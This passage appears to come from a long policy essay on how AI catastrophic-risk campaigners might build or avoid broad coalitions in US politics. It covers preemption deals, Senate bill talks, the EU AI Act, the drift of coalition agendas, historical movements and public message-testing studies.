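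The three-bloc example shows why combining child-safety rules with preemption is dangerous for catastrophic-risk campaigners. With the original numbers, the package is worth −6 to the catastrophic-risk bloc, 0 to the child-safety bloc and +4 to the pro-industry bloc, so the child-safety bloc has no reason to accept it. If negotiators exempt most state laws on children, the child-safety bloc's loss from preemption falls from 5 to 2. The package is then worth +3 to that bloc and passes by two blocs to one, while the catastrophic-risk bloc still loses 6.

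Adding audits would reduce that loss to 1. But the other two blocs would be slightly worse off with audits, and they already have a majority, so the campaigners could ask for audits but couldn't press for them by withholding votes.

Their best protection is a partner that refuses such an offer even when its own part of the deal looks attractive. There are some signs that children's groups would refuse. Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action and several groups founded by bereaved families signed the June 18 letter, which objected to trading good provisions for preemption. However, that letter concerned a different bill, and the draft offered children's groups much less than the White House package did. A parents' group that has worked for years on a bill to protect children online could decide in good faith that passing it is worth three years without some state AI laws.

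Safety campaigners would also be tempted to abandon their allies if Congress offered strong frontier audits in exchange for ending state rules on chatbots and discrimination. Members of an alliance could agree in advance not to support preemption of state laws that another member supports without that member's consent. Nobody could enforce the agreement, but breaking it would make the next alliance harder to form.

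### The Senate tries a narrower deal

By September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, were working on a bill that combined preemption with rules on catastrophic risk alone. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still called it the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year.

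The terms under discussion were stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays Reuters' reporting, says developers would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps.

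Even without provisions on jobs, schools or children, the bill was difficult to negotiate because the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The draft terms, like the earlier proposals, would have overridden state laws. When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee session on the bill would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

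The failure weakens the idea that a bill can avoid trouble by covering only catastrophic risk. A narrow bill avoids arguments over other harms, but people who agree on the subject can still disagree about the remedy. Negotiators also have fewer things to trade. If Klobuchar wanted stronger testing and Cruz wanted a wider override, each could concede only on one of the few points they both cared about. In a larger bill, one of them might have accepted a worse result on testing in return for something on another subject.

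Preemption is particularly hard to trade because some people consider it essential. In early October, Maria Cantwell published a framework for catastrophic risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed a separate draft to make it easier to sue AI developers for harm. The libertarian Cato Institute responded to Cantwell's plan with Juan Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), which argued that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrode state laws and created a single national standard. The September 16 letter argued that a law should leave states free to go further, so a partial override might satisfy neither side.

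Sponsors have some room to bargain between those positions. They could override only the state rules that duplicate a federal duty, start the override when federal audits begin, and let it expire unless Congress renews it. Companies would get one set of frontier rules, and states would keep most of their power. It is unknown whether that would bring in enough Republicans to reach 60 votes.

### Europe's broad law

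The European Union put rules on catastrophic risk in a much wider law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The act bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on companies that build or use it for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

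The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Legislators added it after ChatGPT appeared, when the rest of the law was already well advanced. France, Germany and Italy resisted late in the negotiations and wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, but the final law kept the duties. The European Parliament approved the whole act by 523 votes to 46. No separate vote shows how many members would have supported a law on systemic risk alone, so it is unclear whether bundling was necessary. Bundling did let legislators add the chapter to a bill that most governments already wanted to finish.

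Europe's version of preemption was also easier to accept. The act was meant partly to give companies the same rules in every member country, so national governments gave up some of their freedom to write their own. But they had few AI laws to lose, and they voted on the act themselves in the Council. American governors have no vote in Congress, and California and New York had already passed frontier safety laws when Obernolte and Trahan released their draft.

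The high-risk rules, the broadest part of the European law, have since caused the most trouble. They apply to employers, banks and manufacturers across the continent. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them by more than a year, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It kept the duties for systemic-risk models, which affect a handful of developers and had applied since August 2025. The Commission could therefore treat the two sets of rules differently even though they were in the same act.

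Modest duties also seem to pass more easily than strict ones, judging by California's two bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across several state bills. To follow the European route, an American campaign would also need a broad AI bill that most of Congress was already eager to pass. The Great American AI Act was never such a bill.

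## How partners can displace the original priority

Even when rules on catastrophic risk stay in a broad bill, the alliance behind it may gradually stop working for them. One cause is priority dilution, in which the alliance takes on more aims and spends less time, money and bargaining effort on the original one. Another is agenda capture, in which partners gain enough control to replace the original aim with their own. Founders could quickly refocus a diluted alliance because they still run it, but after capture they would have to persuade the partners who outvoted them.

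### From a longer platform to a dropped demand

Suppose a safety group has ten staff, all working on outside audits of frontier models. It allies with groups that bring 20 more staff and seven more demands. If the alliance divides its 30 staff equally among the eight demands, fewer than four people work on audits. If the partners had brought only two demands, ten people would still work on audits. Partners reduce the work done on the original aim only when they add demands faster than they add resources, although meetings and joint statements also use up some staff time.

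The alliance also has to decide which demands come first. If members vote in proportion to their size, a union with 200,000 members will always outvote a safety group with 5,000, so the union could capture the alliance without doing anything underhand.

Donors can change a coalition's priorities without a vote by its members. Ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Each foundation must make grants in at least one of five areas, which Cheddar's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* lists as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. Catastrophic risk is not one of them. A nonprofit worried about both layoffs and loss of control of AI could get a grant for its work on layoffs and hire people to do it. After a few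 such grants, most of its staff would be working on layoffs, even if nobody there had argued against working on catastrophic risk.

The most damaging loss may come in the final negotiation over a bill. Suppose a bill requires audits and advance notice of layoffs, and sets child-safety rules. It has 55 votes in the Senate and needs 60. Ten more senators will support it if the sponsors remove any one of the three parts, but some current supporters would then withdraw their support.

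| Part removed | New supporters | Supporters who leave | Votes for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-safety rules | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Notice of layoffs | 10 | 9 | 56 |
| Audits | 10 | 3 | 62 |

The bill passes only if the sponsors remove the audits, even though none of the ten senators objected to audits in particular. If six senators had been ready to vote against a bill without audits, removing the audits would have left 59 votes, and the sponsors would have needed another solution. A few firm supporters can protect a demand that most of the alliance cares little about.

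### Leicht on drift and capture

Catastrophic risk is likely to get low priority in such negotiations because few voters rank it first among their worries about AI. In the September 2025 essay that warned about donor-funded movements, Leicht gave further reasons to expect that a popular movement would come to neglect catastrophic risk.

Such a movement would have to recruit people who are upset about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies, because arguments about loss of control have not attracted enough people by themselves. Its members would commit to particular demands and judge the movement by whether those demands were met. Changing a demand can feel like betrayal to them, and arguments over a new direction often split movements.

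AI safety campaigners have to change their demands quite often, because which policies are most useful depends on how companies build AI and how competitive Chinese models are. According to Leicht, a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would already have been unworkable in 2025, as would rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations. The safety field was mostly asking for modest measures such as transparency and whistleblower protection, which Leicht thought too small to rally a crowd.

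Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show supporters that they are still pursuing the same goal. Some apparent victories in AI could even increase the risk, such as a company keeping its most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them.

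Leicht expects a movement in this position to drift. It would keep pressing outdated demands or take up loosely related ones, and more popular causes, such as hostility to large companies, would increasingly shape its actions. He expects the 2028 election to be fairly populist and thinks this would make drift more likely. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that regulates AI but does little about catastrophic risk.

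Leicht's example of an alliance that could not easily move to a new issue was the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, but that campaign had one large demand that stayed the same until the referendum. AI safety had no policy goal of that size, so Leicht thought it lacked what had kept the Leave campaign focused.

The essay is a forecast and doesn't measure how often movements drift. Its most convincing point is the lack of a visible sign of progress. Incident reports might provide one, but the number of incidents could rise simply because companies reported more of them. The argument about changing demands is weaker, because some demands have lasted. California's SB 1047 included outside audits in 2024, the FRONTIER Act still included them two years later, and the European Union's AI Act still uses the 10²⁵ threshold. A month after the essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute's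 call for a ban on superintelligence gave campaigners a demand about as large and simple as leaving the European Union, though it divides the safety movement.

Leicht prefers separate constituency groups that each keep to their own issue. Encode, for example, has combined its standing as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Other groups could represent workers or artists. If one group's priorities shifted, the others would carry on, and the technical safety organisations would still control their own agenda. But the separate groups might not add much support for that agenda, because a group for artists, for example, has little reason to spend its influence on rules against loss of control.

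### What staying out would cost

In the Transformer article, Alex McCoy replied that Leicht's view reflects a kind of "anti-politics" in the AI safety community. McCoy argued that if safety campaigners refuse to organise, the groups that do will shape the law and will have no particular reason to include catastrophic risk, so staying out of broad alliances also gives up the priority.

Suppose Congress will pass some AI law in the next few years whatever safety campaigners do. If they take no part, the law has a 5% chance of including serious audits of frontier models. If they join a broad alliance and audits slip to fifth place on its list of priorities, the chance is 15%. Joining is then better than taking no part, despite the lower priority. But if the campaigners could reach 20% by working alone as specialists, that would be better than joining.

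McCoy and Leicht therefore disagree mainly about how much a small group of experts can achieve. Leicht wants safety campaigners to keep advising legislators while other groups provide the popular pressure. The FRONTIER Act is some evidence for this approach, because specialists helped get strong rules into a serious bill without a mass movement behind it. But the bill still lacked the votes to pass in the autumn of 2026, which is evidence for McCoy's view.

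### The antiwar movement after Democrats won

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan provides unusually good data on what happens when many of an alliance's members care more about something else. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas, 2011) draws on 5,398 surveys of demonstrators, interviews with leaders, and Heaney and Rojas's own observations. According to a University of Michigan summary, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), they conducted the surveys at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and interviewed 40 leaders.

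Many of the antiwar demonstrators were Democrats who opposed the Republicans as well as the wars. Their party won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. Democrats then left the movement, even though President Obama kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. Their share of demonstrators fell from 37% in January 2009 to 19% that November, while the share of third-party members rose from 16% to 34%. The movement's largest and broadest coalition collapsed, and smaller, more radical ones took its place.

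The protests shrank from over 100,000 people on January 27, 2007 to crowds in the hundreds in October 2009, according to a Wall Street Journal article on the study, quoted in Econlib (2011). The article also said that Democrats' share of protesters fell from about 50% to roughly 20% over the whole period.

The departure of Democrats can't directly explain most of that decline. If a crowd of 100,000 is half Democrats, and enough of them leave to reduce their share to 20% while everyone else stays, about 62,500 people remain. A crowd of 500 that is 20% Democrats has only 400 non-Democrats, compared with 50,000 before, so nearly all of them had stopped coming too. Heaney and Rojas argue that without Democrats the movement could no longer reach a critical mass, which might explain why others left. But Iraq had also become less deadly for American troops by 2009, and the financial crisis was competing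 for attention.

Partisanship is only one of the causes the two researchers give. In passages from their later book, *Party in the Street*, quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, they also mention burnout, internal conflict, lack of money and frustration at the lack of policy success. Their evidence for partisanship is that Democrats were more likely than other activists to reduce their participation over time, to think Obama was managing the wars well, and to move on to other issues.

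The progressive group MoveOn changed its priorities without changing its official positions. After Obama's election, it still opposed the wars but put its effort into health care, which mattered more to its mostly Democratic members. No outside partner had taken control of it. David Swanson, the antiwar activist who wrote the ZNetwork review, thinks the change began earlier and that leaders were more to blame. He says MoveOn polled its members in March 2007 on the Democratic leadership's war-funding bill without telling them about a rival plan to fund only a withdrawal.

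Heaney and Rojas do not conclude that movements should avoid political parties. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement* notes that they also studied the Tea Party and Occupy Wall Street. Of the three movements, the Tea Party was the closest to an established party and had the most success. It also had rich donors and wanted lower taxes, which that party already supported.

AI campaigners could face a similar problem. In the midterms, AI-skeptic groups spent far more on attacking Republicans than on attacking Democrats, and Democrats then won Congress. The antiwar movement was in a similar position at the end of 2006, when the opposition had won Congress but not yet the White House. A safety campaign will learn more about its progressive partners when a Democratic committee chair delays a bill on frontier models, or when a Democratic president opposes one. If those partners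 mainly wanted to defeat Trump's party, they may then decide that other issues are more urgent.

### An alliance that kept its aim

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines kept its founding aim as it grew from six organisations in 1992 to more than 1,000 in about 60 countries by 1997. Its members included medical charities, veterans' groups, churches and human-rights organisations. They also wanted help for victims and money for clearing mines, but their central demand was a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. During the final treaty negotiations in 1997, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. The campaign urged governments to refuse, and they did. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty without the United States.

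We can't infer from one successful case how often broad alliances keep their aims, and the landmine campaign had advantages that AI safety lacks. Its demand was easy to state and did not depend on the latest technology. Campaigners could count mines and casualties. The campaign could also succeed without the most powerful country in the negotiations, because a treaty can work for the countries that join it. A federal AI bill with 55 supporters in the Senate usually can't pass, so its backers face more pressure to give up a demand.

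### Counting the demands in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Two American-led alliances use the phrase "pro-human" for a wide set of concerns about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025, is involved in both. In March 2026 the institute published a declaration with faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). By December, 313 organisations and more than 900 prominent people, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

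The declaration has 33 principles under five headings. In the table, a principle counts as direct if it is about keeping control of powerful AI or preventing an irreversible loss of human choice. It counts as partial if it would help with catastrophic risk but also covers more ordinary harms.

| Heading | Principles | Direct | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | 1 | 0 |
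| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 7 | 5 |

The seven direct principles are 21% of the total. Including the partial ones, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, raises the share to 36%. A stricter reader might count only five direct principles, or 15%, by leaving out the two general ones on human control, which could also apply to hiring software.

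These percentages count every principle equally, although the principles clearly differ in importance. The declaration repeats the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, with almost the same conditions, and this demand could affect catastrophic risk more than several of the others combined. The principles on human control also come first, which suggests that the organisers did not intend to play them down. But the ban is now one of 33 demands, whereas it was the only one in the 2025 statement.

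The count also doesn't measure how strongly the signatories support each principle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, they agree with the "spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the labour federation, added a statement that endorses the five headings and lists eight policies of its own, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and training for workers, but none specifically about catastrophic risk. If its lobbyists work from their own list, they may do little to advance the superintelligence demand.

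Partners can also change the emphasis when they promote the declaration. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page by the campaign group Ekō, asks people to sign because of billionaires, surveillance, addicted children and rising energy bills. It says that AI should not "wipe us out", but doesn't explain how it could. A person who signs because of an electricity bill has technically endorsed a ban on superintelligence, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for that ban.

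The institute itself emphasises different issues on different occasions. Two days after the midterms, Kleinman (2026), who heads its US policy work, declared in *Statement* that the pro-human movement was winning and criticised AI companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centers. Kleinman did not mention catastrophic risk. But in September the institute had called for immediate limits on AI systems that improve themselves, so this statement alone does not show that it has abandoned its original concern.

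According to TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the declaration's organisers, thinks child safety offers the best chance of making companies test AI before release. He thinks the tests could later cover broader dangers. The declaration's principle on testing before release covers chatbots and names suicidal thoughts and mental-health crises, along with "other known harms". Once a testing office exists, adding a test for help with biological weapons would probably be easier than creating a second office. But by then the parents' groups would already have what they wanted, and safety campaigners would need to give them a new reason to stay involved.

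### The Pro-Human AI Coalition's workstreams

The other alliance is the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which more than 50 organisations launched on September 15, 2026, the date of Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). It has five workstreams:

- coordinating state, federal and international policy
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
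- developing campaign messages
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

None of them mentions catastrophic risk, although the coalition says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair".

A score of zero out of five is less bad than it sounds, because most of the workstreams are methods. The policy group, for example, could spend all or none of its time on audits of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute has one of the five places on the steering committee, and the coalition's members include groups such as AI Safety Asia. Omidyar, the philanthropic network that leads the foundations' $500 million programme with MacArthur, has another place on the committee. The makeup of the committee and the membership doesn't show which issues will get the coalition's attention.

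Its budget, its staff's working hours and a record of what it asked legislators for would be much better evidence. Showing dilution also requires a comparison over time. The coalition was broad from the start, so it had no narrower aim of its own to displace, but the Future of Life Institute could be spending time on the coalition that it once spent on superintelligence. If the institute's work on frontier models shrinks over the next year while the coalition's other projects grow, Leicht's prediction will look much stronger.

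### Safeguards and how they fail

An alliance can write down the minimum provisions a bill must contain to get its support. These need to be specific, such as "independent audits before a company uses a new frontier model", because partners could claim that almost any bill contained "strong safety standards". Specific provisions may go out of date, so the partners need to review them from time to time, and each review gives them a chance to weaken the provisions. A partner can also still leave the alliance to support a weaker bill.

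If the groups keep separate budgets, with each paying its own people and contributing only to shared costs, the safety group's ten staff can stay on audits however many demands the alliance adds. But a senator who gives the alliance half an hour will still hear about all eight demands. Separate budgets also can't keep the public interested. In the passages ZNetwork quotes, Heaney and Rojas found that the main antiwar organisations, which had built up money and staff, tried harder to mobilise people in 2007 and 2008 while individual activists were losing interest.

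Veto rights can protect a small group from a much larger one, but they make agreement harder. If each of ten partners independently has a 10% chance of blocking any joint statement, only 35% of statements will get through. *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2025) models a related problem in which two players want different reforms. Both dislike the status quo, but they can replace it only by agreeing on one reform, and neither knows whether the other would accept its second choice. A player who rules out the other's reform too early may prevent a compromise that both would have preferred to the status quo. A safety group that would rather have audits by unlicensed auditors than no audits could make this mistake by vetoing every bill that doesn't license auditors.

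A narrower veto might work better. The safety group could block any attempt to remove audits from the written minimum but have no veto over the alliance's position on copyright or data centers. Its partners could still form a new alliance without it, so the veto's strength depends on how much they need the safety group's money, expertise or votes in Congress.

Partners can also agree to disband after one bill. This gives them less time to add demands, and they have no permanent staff who benefit from finding new causes. The coalition against the moratorium on state AI laws worked much like this, and it never had to settle on a wider platform. But the partners would need to decide in advance what counts as the same bill. If the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have to reintroduce it, the new version could require different audits or override more state law.

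After a coalition wins and disbands, someone still has to defend the auditors' budget and watch how the agency writes its rules, and former partners may be less willing to help by then. Heaney and Rojas (2008), in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement*, found that the end of a coalition weakened the ties between its former partners, though existing networks reduced the effect on the wider movement. Their case was a split between rival antiwar coalitions, so partners who disband as planned after winning a law may stay on better terms.

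## What a wider message does to public understanding

Many people who join a broad coalition because of their electricity bills will never have heard of outside audits of frontier models. Some campaigners expect them to learn about catastrophic risk later, while others think a message about electricity bills makes that less likely.

### Four ways to fit a message to an audience

A frame is a movement's account of what is wrong, who is to blame and what to do about it. In 1986 the sociologists David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford described four ways in which movements align their frames with what potential recruits already think.

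Frame bridging links people who hold compatible views but have not been in contact. A protest march in London in February 2026 is close to an example. According to PauseAI (2026), its British branch wanted a global pause on frontier research, a new group called Pull the Plug opposed harm from current AI products, and a third group, Assemble, promoted citizens' assemblies. All three kept their own aims but wanted more democratic control over AI.

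Frame amplification strengthens a belief that people already hold. A campaign for audits could stress that humans should stay in charge of AI, since most voters already agree. In a March 2026 poll published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose human control with strong oversight and limits, and respondents preferred control to speed by eight to one.

Frame extension means widening a movement's message to cover concerns that are incidental to its main aim but matter to potential recruits. A group worried about loss of control of AI does this when it starts campaigning about children's chatbots.

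Frame transformation changes how people understand a subject. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a clever tool might come to see it as something that could act against the people who built it.

Snow and colleagues also warned that a movement can blur its original purpose by widening its message too far. The danger is greatest for campaigners who want drastic measures such as a pause, because few people will support one while they still think of AI as a clever tool. Talking about chatbots and children may bring those people to a meeting without changing their minds about what AI could become.

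### "AI is out of control"

A campaign with the slogan "AI is out of control" lets people with different worries join, as the word "safety" does in Critch's conflationary alliances. But a senator who sees them march can't tell whether they want age limits, a zoning rule or audits, and the marchers may not know either.

Suppose 1,000 people hear the specific message that companies may build systems they can't shut down and that the law should require outside audits. A hundred of them become supporters, and 80 of those supporters can explain what the audits are for. Another 1,000 people hear only the slogan. Three times as many become supporters, but only 45 of those 300 can explain the audits, about half as many as in the first group.

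The campaign can still catch up by later explaining audits to the other 255 supporters. If 35 of them, about one in seven, understand the explanation, the campaign will have as many informed supporters as the specific message produced, and many more supporters overall. The slogan is therefore a good choice if people keep listening after they join. These numbers are invented, and hardly anyone has measured the real ones.

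### Do worries about AI compete?

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

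In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings relative to the control group.

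| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

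The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Reading a few headlines about extinction evidently doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the minutes afterward.

That leaves much of the original complaint unanswered. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out critics' claims that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions and turns legislators' attention towards future systems. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for these causal claims, but a survey of public worries could not refute them, because talk of extinction could take up legislators' time even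 if voters' concern didn't change.

For a broad coalition, the reverse effect matters more, namely whether a campaign that leads with jobs or children raises or lowers support for rules on catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only headlines about immediate harms, but their article gives no estimate of how those headlines changed views of existential risk. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate this without a new survey. The result would measure concern rather than support for a law, and there seems to be no published experiment on how such messages affect that support.

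*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually accompanies concern about others rather than replacing it. This may be right, but talking about extinction could affect concern about jobs differently from how talking about jobs affects concern about loss of control. Most people already worry about AI and jobs, so a story about extinction would have to displace a firmly held concern. Fewer people have settled views about loss of control, and a campaign about something else might leave the rest without any.

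### What people say would move them

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known American message test. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI. The team surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

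Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last. Mental health had only three messages, and its low score came from one of them, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality. Without that message, its average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best and worst about equally often.

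The October test ranked messages, not worries. People aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth out of six, and most other groups put it last or second to last. Transformer goes further than these results when it says existential risk came last in every demographic group in Seismic's 2025 poll.

Messages about AI and weapons did better than messages about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI system that helps someone kill thousands of people with a virus is a catastrophic risk, so a narrow coalition could talk about weapons instead of extinction without campaigning on jobs or children.

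Asking people to choose between messages also reveals little about how many support each cause. Suppose 70% of people would sign a petition about jobs, 65% one about children and 60% one about extinction. If most people found extinction slightly less compelling than the others, it would repeatedly come last in these tests, even though a majority would sign. Polls that ask about one subject at a time produce different results, as the declaration's poll shows. The table compares it with Seismic's 2025 survey, Verasight's *What worries people about AI* and a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026).

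| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as reported by Trippenbach and colleagues | June 2025, about 10,000 people in five countries | Concern about AI's effects | Relationships 60%, jobs 57% |
| Verasight | September 3–8, 2025, 1,519 people | At least some concern about each problem | Misinformation 86%, job loss 82%, bias 81%, relationships with AI 67% |
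| Quinnipiac University | March 2026, Americans | Whether AI will increase or reduce job opportunities | Reduce 70%, up from 56% in April 2025 |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026, 1,004 likely voters | Support for the declaration's demands | Protecting children 73%, company liability 72%, prohibiting superintelligence 69% |

In the last row, the most popular demand is only four points ahead of the prohibition on superintelligence. A campaign commissioned that poll, so 69% is probably too high. The poll still suggests that the public isn't hostile to rules on catastrophic risk, even though people don't consider the subject their top priority.

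One reason may be that they think disaster is unlikely. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. Both groups considered existential outcomes much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging if they happened. (Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the damage about equally.) Campaigners who describe how terrible extinction would be are therefore arguing a point that people already accept.

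It is unclear whether concern about losing control of AI has changed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder, says Seismic found that concern had dropped from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who had access to the same survey, say it has held steady at around 60% in various polls. The figures may come from different questions, so neither is a sound basis for strategy until someone compares the wording.

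### Preferring a message and acting on it

The same post describes a randomised trial that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. Its 3,467 British participants each read about one of several AI harms, and the Lab then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores appear to be relative to the top theme, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

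Messages about jobs did much worse here than in the American test, where they came first. The American test had no environmental messages, and its participants compared messages instead of reading about one subject at length. Trippenbach and colleagues found a further reason in their focus groups. People cared a great deal about their jobs, but many thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the problem with politics. A data center is easier to fight because people can attend a planning meeting. In the Lab's trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and present harm moved people more than future harm.

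More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, but the petition was about regulation in general, so somebody who signed after reading about water use might want only limits on data centers. The Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also included an American experiment, but according to the 2026 post, no representative trial of this kind exists for the United States, where the bills in question are.

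### Adding a weaker argument to a stronger one

Campaigners who can't decide between messages may be tempted to use them all. Psychologists have studied what happens when people hear strong and weak arguments together, though not in campaigns about AI.

In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three strong arguments for a proposal, three weak ones, or all six. Students the proposal wouldn't affect agreed most when they read all six, apparently because they noticed how many arguments there were and didn't examine them. Students with a personal stake read more carefully, and adding the weak arguments to the strong ones persuaded them neither more nor less.

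In 2017, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar found in experiments on drug advertisements that people who read a list of serious and minor side effects judged the drug's side effects less severe overall than people who read only the serious ones. Readers of the longer list seem to have averaged the risks instead of adding them up. If one danger rates 9 out of 10 and another rates 3, adding gives 12 but averaging gives 6, so including the second danger makes the list seem milder.

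By analogy, a leaflet that warns about both engineered viruses and irritating chatbots might make AI seem less dangerous than a leaflet about viruses alone. However, most readers do not see job losses and harm to children as minor. Many people think extinction is improbable, so adding it to a campaign about children could damage that campaign. Child-safety groups therefore have their own reason to be wary of a shared message. The easiest solution is for partners to campaign together for a bill but give each audience only the argument that suits it.

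### Understanding first

The London march drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march a great success in bringing together AI ethics and AI safety, and says PauseAI and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers.

*Joseph Miller's Quick takes* announced the march on February 4 and observed that most people in AI safety like big-tent protests in theory but have misgivings about the reality. Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, gave the group its own demands and sign-up page to keep its message distinct.

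One misgiving rests on the view that only drastic measures, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight advanced AI chips or negotiating a pause with China, would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, politicians will not adopt such measures unless the people involved understand the danger fairly accurately. Those people would have to understand that AI is steadily becoming more capable, that laboratories are trying to build something far more intelligent than any human, and that they want AI to speed up its own development. They would also have to understand that nobody knows how to control such a system reliably, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

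When they hear "superintelligence", many people imagine a better chatbot rather than something that could do science by itself and outwit its opponents. Even people who work at AI laboratories sometimes slip into this. Discussing present harms unrelated to the control problem does not correct the misunderstanding.

Supporters of this argument concede that it would be much weaker if a feasible and useful measure already existed and lacked only votes. The FRONTIER Act may be such a measure. For an audit law to pass, a few dozen legislators and their staff have to understand what auditors should test, and voters mainly have to want companies supervised. A halt in development would impose large and visible costs, so many more people would have to understand the reason for it.

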